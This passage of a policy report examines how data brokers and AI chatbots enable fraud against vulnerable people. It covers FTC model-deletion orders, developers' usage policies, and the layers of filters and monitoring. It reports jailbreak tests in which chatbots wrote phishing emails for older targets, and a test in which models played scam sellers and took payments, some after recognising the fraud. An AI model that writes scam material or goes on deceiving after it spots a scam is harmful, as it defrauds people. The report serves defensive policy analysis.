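
A model keeps what it learned from records even after they are deleted, so the FTC has ordered some companies to destroy their models as well. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy, to delete the Facebook data the firm had obtained by deception and any algorithms derived from that data. In 2021 it required Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, to delete face-recognition models trained on users' photos. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built with data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

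The FTC's 2024 order against X-Mode, a broker that sold records of people's movements, is the one closest to the trade in lists. The FTC alleged that the data could reveal visits to clinics and places of worship. The order required X-Mode to delete its past location data and any products derived from it, unless the company got people's consent or made the data anonymous.

An order like this would have been appropriate for Epsilon, which could keep any models trained on fraud victims' data. Losing a model can also hurt a company more than a fine, because the company loses the advantage it gained from misusing the data. But the FTC needs to know which models were trained on the data, and a company that keeps poor records may not know itself. The order also binds only the companies it names, so a customer that has already bought a list and trained its own response model on it can keep that model.

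### The industry's case for keeping data available

Data companies argue that limits on their sales would help fraudsters, because banks and shops use the same data to catch them. Telesign told Hassan's staff that it doesn't sell personal information as traditional brokers do, but gives merchants information about potential customers to protect the merchants from fraud. Credit header data has a similar use. When someone applies for a bank account in a retired teacher's name, the bank can check how long the phone number on the application has been linked to the teacher. The applicant is probably genuine if the number has belonged to the teacher for ten years, but if it first appeared last week, the bank has a reason to call the old number.

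This is a strong argument against deleting all such data, but a weaker one for selling lists. The bank already has a name and needs to know whether the other details match it. A broker can confirm this without giving the bank data on anyone else. A fraudster looking for targets needs the names of people who look promising in the broker's data. A rule could therefore allow checks on one named applicant at a time while restricting sales of lists chosen by age, illness or debt. Fraudsters might still misuse the checks to confirm stolen details, so the broker would have to verify its customers and watch for unusual numbers of queries.

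The Bureau's withdrawn rule would have allowed much of this checking, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act already permits reports for transactions that a consumer starts, such as opening an account. Searching many people's records for fraud rings would have been harder to fit within the Act, and the industry had better grounds for concern about that.

The Delete Act handles the conflict more directly by letting a broker refuse to delete data it reasonably needs for security, but barring it from using that data for marketing or any other purpose. The broker can continue fraud checks, but the person should no longer appear on the lists it sells. An auditor could test this by asking a broker for the names of everyone whose data it kept under this exemption and searching for them in the lists it has sold since.

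## Refusals and misuse monitoring by AI developers

A fraudster who already has a list of names could use a language model to write code that ranks them, draft the letters and answer the people who reply. Limits on data brokers don't prevent this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to use their models for fraud, train the models to refuse requests to help with it, and look for customers who break the rules.

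### What the rules forbid

Customers who violate an AI developer's usage policy could lose their accounts. The current policies are OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026; Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November according to the tracking website ConductAtlas; and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024).

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
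|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting vulnerable people | Banned, with no list of vulnerabilities | Banned, "including based on age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation" | No specific rule |
| Profiling | No classifying people by social behaviour or personal traits | No scoring people's trustworthiness or social behaviour without notice or consent | No tracking people without consent |
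| Manipulation | No manipulating or deceiving people | No manipulative techniques that impair decisions | Covers deception only |

Anthropic's list of vulnerabilities closely follows the one in the EU's AI Act, but the word "including" means the list isn't exhaustive, and Anthropic's rule doesn't require significant harm. OpenAI's rule has no list. Both policies could therefore protect people whom the Act may leave out, such as the lonely, the bereaved and past victims of fraud. Google's policy protects them from scams, but it has no obvious rule against using its models to find lonely people for an accurately described loan.

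Read literally, OpenAI's rule on profiling is so broad that it covers a bank scoring its customers' risk of being scammed. Anthropic avoids this problem by exempting analysis that people have agreed to, such as fraud detection on a financial account. OpenAI can approve exceptions for particular partners, and Google can make exceptions for science, education or a substantial public benefit.

Developers also publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) prohibits using its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that this prohibition and the document's other "red lines" did not change in the version of 29 October 2026. The 2025 version relied mainly on safeguards outside the model against ordinary scams, because a scam depends on what someone does with the text.

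The 2025 version also told the model to refuse anyone who reveals an illegal aim, even if it would give somebody else the same help. If the aim was unclear and no other rule applied, the model should usually assume good intentions. For example, it should refuse to calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for a user who wants to build the bomb, but should calculate it for a user who simply asks.

### Three requests for nearly the same code

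Suppose three people each ask a chatbot to write a program that ranks the people in a file:

| Who asks | Data on each person | Outcome to predict |
|---|---|---|
| A charity ranking its donors | Age, postcode, past gifts | Gave after the last appeal |
| A bank ranking customers by scam risk | Age, payments, past scam reports | Lost money to a scam |
| A fraudster ranking widowed people | Age, purchases, date of bereavement | Paid after a prize letter |

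All three programs would fit a response model to the people whose outcome is already known and use it to rank everyone else. They might differ only in their column names and a line that keeps only widowed people.

A chatbot should refuse a fraudster who describes the plan this openly. But the harm comes from how the ranked list is used, and the requester decides how much of that to mention. If the request is only to rank people by likely response, the chatbot can't tell the fraudster from the charity. Refusing all such requests would also turn away shops, hospitals and political parties.

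Simpler requests raise the same problem. In another example from the 2025 Model Spec, a user uploads a directory of former students and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. OpenAI wanted the model to comply, which is reasonable because someone organising a reunion would need this information. But a fraudster could use the same spreadsheet to find older people to phone, since class year indicates age. OpenAI acknowledged that the model often lacks the context to judge such requests.

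Other requests from the same account can supply some of that context. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 1,000 people who ask for ranking code is a fraudster. One user also asks for a letter announcing a prize, which is 100 times as common among the fraudsters as among the others. Later the user wants replies to people asking where their prize is, which is a further 20 times as common among fraudsters. If the two signs are independent, the odds that this user is a fraudster are

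1/999 × 100 × 20 ≈ 2,

or a probability of about 67%. After the letter alone it was only 9%, so about ten of every 11 users with that history would be honest. A ban at that point would be unfair, but by the time the replies arrive, somebody should look at the account.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI's 2026 revision of its Model Spec added a section on how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend. Mowshowitz notes that the section also warns against overgeneralising from a user's history. That warning matters for misuse monitoring because a widow who keeps asking about prize letters has probably received some.

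### What each safeguard can see

In Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, described how chatbots usually handle a request. Filters check the request before it reaches the model. The model, trained to be helpful but avoid harm, then replies or refuses. More filters check the reply before the user sees it. Developers also monitor accounts over longer periods.

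| Safeguard | What it can see | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on requests | What the user asks for | Whether the stated purpose is true |
| Trained refusal | The conversation, and any files or memories the model has | What the user does afterwards |
| Filter on replies | The finished text or code | Who will receive it |
| Account monitoring | Patterns across many conversations | Work done with other tools |

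The code produced for the three ranking requests would be almost identical, so a filter on replies would have little basis for distinguishing them. It would be more likely to catch the letters, because a letter offering a prize for a fee looks like a scam regardless of who requested it. These safeguards should therefore work better against scam messages than against the selection of victims. A user could still avoid them all by requesting only the code and writing the letter without the model.

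Account monitoring covers the most activity, but it often catches misuse only after the model has already helped. Anthropic may warn users, slow or limit their access, or close their accounts, and it notes that a real-time block doesn't by itself mean that the user broke the rules. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, describes a mix of automated detection and human review. Google notifies users of confirmed violations, may restrict repeat violators, and allows appeals.

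OpenAI also relies on monitoring to control persuasion. According to Fortune (2025), the company said in April 2025 that it would stop testing new models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, and would instead restrict political uses and watch for violations. That decision gave up a chance to learn how persuasive a model was before fraudsters could use it. Monitoring is still necessary, because harm depends heavily on how a model is used.

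Refusals also can't prevent targeting that a model has learned in training, as the therapy chatbot did, because no user asks for it.

### Phishing emails for older volunteers

In 2025 Reuters reporters asked six chatbots for phishing emails aimed at older people. The chatbots mostly refused when the fraud was explicit, but the reporters eventually got deceptive emails from all six. Grok refused one request, then granted it a few minutes later in a new session.

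*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025), a study done with Reuters, reports a larger test of the underlying models. Each of six models received 40 requests, ten of each of four kinds, and another AI model judged whether the replies contained usable phishing material. Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. Each of the other four models complied with at least one kind of request at least 70% of the time.

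Even a model that refuses nine in ten fraudulent requests can give little protection, because a fraudster can keep trying and may need only one good email. But repeated refusals on one account are a warning sign that the developer can act on.

The researchers then tested some AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers in California. They sent 268 emails, one to three per person, and 12 people (11%) clicked on a link. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be from about 6% to 18%.

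Reuters compares this result, 11% of people, with a rate per email from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients sent millions of test scam emails to their own employees and fooled the recipient 5.8% of the time. Per email, the older volunteers clicked 4.5% of the time (12 of 268), slightly less often than the employees. The emails and the people were also different, so neither comparison shows whether older people are easier or harder to fool.

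Other features of the trial could have raised or lowered the click rate. The reporters chose the nine most promising emails from several dozen, which probably raised it. The volunteers, some of whom belonged to a computer club, knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days, which may have made them more cautious. Nobody received an email written by a person for comparison, so the trial can't show whether AI made the emails more convincing.

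Eight of the 12 clicks were on emails written by Meta's chatbot, and Heiding and Lermen call Meta's models the most successful. Reuters points out that the study wasn't designed to compare chatbots. With only nine emails, one or two appealing offers could easily account for the difference.

One of the people who clicked was an 85-year-old retired doctor. The previous Christmas, he had given his card details to a real scammer who claimed he owed delivery fees. Unlike chatbot developers, his bank could see the payment, and it blocked the $200 charge.

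### Newer tests of refusal

The marketplace test that Squire published in November 2026 used newer models and a less obvious fraud. Because the instructions never called the advance fee a scam, each model had to work out for itself what was wrong. Each played the seller in 120 conversations:

| Model | Refused | Warned the buyer | Buyer paid | Buyer paid after the model had recognised the scam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
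| Grok | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Muse | 0 | 55 | 58 | 4 |
| Kimi | 9 | 4 | 99 | 29 |
| Claude Opus | 3 | 4 | 25 | 25 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 104 | 9 |
| GLM | 0 | 0 | 102 | 1 |
| Nemotron | 0 | 0 | 92 | 0 |
| GPT | 0 | 0 | 90 | Not available |
| Qwen | 0 | 0 | 89 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 78 | 65 |

GLM, Nemotron and Qwen obtained 283 payments in total and had recognised the scam in only one of those conversations. The two Claude models obtained 103 payments, 90 of them in conversations where they had recognised the scam. Better training in spotting scams might help GLM, but the Claude models mostly needed to act on what they had recognised. Although Opus rarely refused, it did much less harm than Sonnet because most of its conversations ended without an advance payment.

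Comparing these results with those from 2025 also shows that one test reveals little about a company's models. Grok wrote phishing emails in 2025 but refused every conversation in Squire's test. GPT-5 had been among the models most reluctant to help with phishing, but the GPT model Squire tested never refused. Both the models and the tasks had changed. A refusal count also doesn't show whether Grok would refuse to help an honest seller who wants a deposit for delivery.

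Some tests cover manipulation that doesn't involve fraud. *DeflectBench* (2026) asked four models to write fallacious arguments. Claude and GPT-5.5 refused most of the requests, and the other two almost never refused. Claude and GPT-5.5 tended to refuse the same requests, but GPT-5.5 wrote a fallacy with no label or disclaimer more than 40 times as often as Claude. Anyone can delete a disclaimer, however. When these two models complied, they used a different fallacy from the one requested about half the time, which makes them less reliable tools for a manipulator.

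Models don't always follow their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' own rules, and the best-scoring one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 84%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79% and did worse on avoiding political manipulation. Both models are now old, but the Claude models' behaviour in Squire's test suggests that the problem remains.

### Scams and profiling in threat reports

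Developers sometimes publish reports of the misuse they find. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to turn stolen data into profiles of the victims. Such profiles could help a criminal choose targets and write to them, and this one did not need to buy a list from a broker.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes several scam operations, including romance scams. One network targeted men in their 40s with medical jobs, presumably because they were likely to have savings. This crude form of selection needs no response model.

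According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), the company banned accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, that had used ChatGPT to plan surveillance and profile people, including critics.

Much of the help that scammers get from chatbots looks innocent. Three people forced to work in Southeast Asian scam compounds told Reuters that they routinely used ChatGPT to translate, rehearse conversations and answer victims' questions convincingly. A single request to translate "I miss you too" is no reason for a refusal, but a scam is much easier to recognise when one account translates that message for 40 people in a day under several names.

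Evidence from outside the chatbot can also help developers detect misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-written social media posts and led to a website posing as an expert institute. That case involved propaganda, but a developer could similarly take messages that fraud victims give their banks and search for the accounts that produced them. The developer would need strict rules about who may search users' conversations and why.

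The totals in these reports are a poor measure of how much fraud the companies prevent, partly because neither company can count the fraudsters it missed. OpenAI (2025) had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, but these included influence operations and hacking as well as scams. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025. But Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons other than fraud, such as using Claude from a country it doesn't serve, and one fraudster can hold many accounts.

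### Tools that developers don't control

In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The pause may limit what future models add to fraud, but it doesn't affect models that are already available, and Squire's results show that many of those can carry out a simple scam.

Better filters also protect only the models that run on a developer's own servers. Anyone with a suitable computer can run an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters. The model then runs without filters or account monitoring unless the person running it adds them, and the developer has no account to ban. The only built-in safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which users can weaken with further training.

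In Squire's test, refusal was already weak among the model families best known for open weights. Kimi, DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen together refused ten of 480 conversations, and the buyer paid in 394. If fraudsters can easily switch to such models, a ban from ChatGPT mainly slows them down and perhaps lowers the quality of their work. A ban can still be worthwhile, particularly against operations that depend on one service for translation, but the number of bans overstates how much fraud they prevent.

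Choosing victims doesn't require a language model. Epsilon's staff were selling modelled lists years before ChatGPT existed, and a programmer can fit a response model in a few lines with free statistical software. A refusal might delay a fraudster who can't program, but that person could buy a ready-made list instead. Refusals can do more against a fraudster who needs large amounts of convincing conversation, which older software could not supply. Tailoring that conversation with personal data adds little on average, so the fraudster gets most of the benefit without it.

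Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Reuters that the company with the loosest rules has an advantage in attracting users. Heiding and Lermen suggest that governments consider making misuse monitoring compulsory and holding developers liable for losses caused by inadequate safeguards. Liability would give a company a financial reason to act when its model detects a scam. But it would be hard to apply to open-weight models, because a victim may never learn which model generated the messages or who had altered it.

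### Researchers and carers who need help

Willner told Reuters that defences against fraud reject some legitimate requests and grant some harmful ones. For example, a man whose mother keeps answering prize letters might upload ten of them and ask which ones she would be most likely to believe, given that she is recently widowed and worried about money. A useful answer has to discuss her weaknesses, which a fraudster would also want to know about. The chatbot could explain what makes each letter persuasive and how to talk to her about it, but decline to write a more persuasive one. That would give the son nearly all the help he needs and be much less useful to a fraudster.

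This compromise doesn't work for researchers who need to send deceptive messages, for instance to test whether personal facts make phishing more effective. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Muir, Burnat and Joinson (2026) compared five developers' terms and found that they differed greatly in how strict and specific they were, and that they posed particular complications for security research and psychology. A study that one company permits may therefore break another's rules.

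Testing the safeguards can also break developers' rules. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic requires prior authorisation for attempts to bypass its safeguards. Repeating Heiding and Lermen's test on either company's models would apparently require that company's permission, which gives the companies a say in who measures their refusals. Google's exception for scientific work is more promising, but Google decides when to grant it.

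Anthropic runs programmes that give vetted users adjusted safeguards, including ones for cybersecurity and the life sciences. A similar programme for fraud could admit university researchers with ethics approval, banks and consumer-protection agencies. The developer could then check each applicant's identity and project instead of relying on a stated purpose, which anybody can type. Approved accounts would still need monitoring, because LeapLab and Epsilon knew who their customers were and still sold data to fraudsters.
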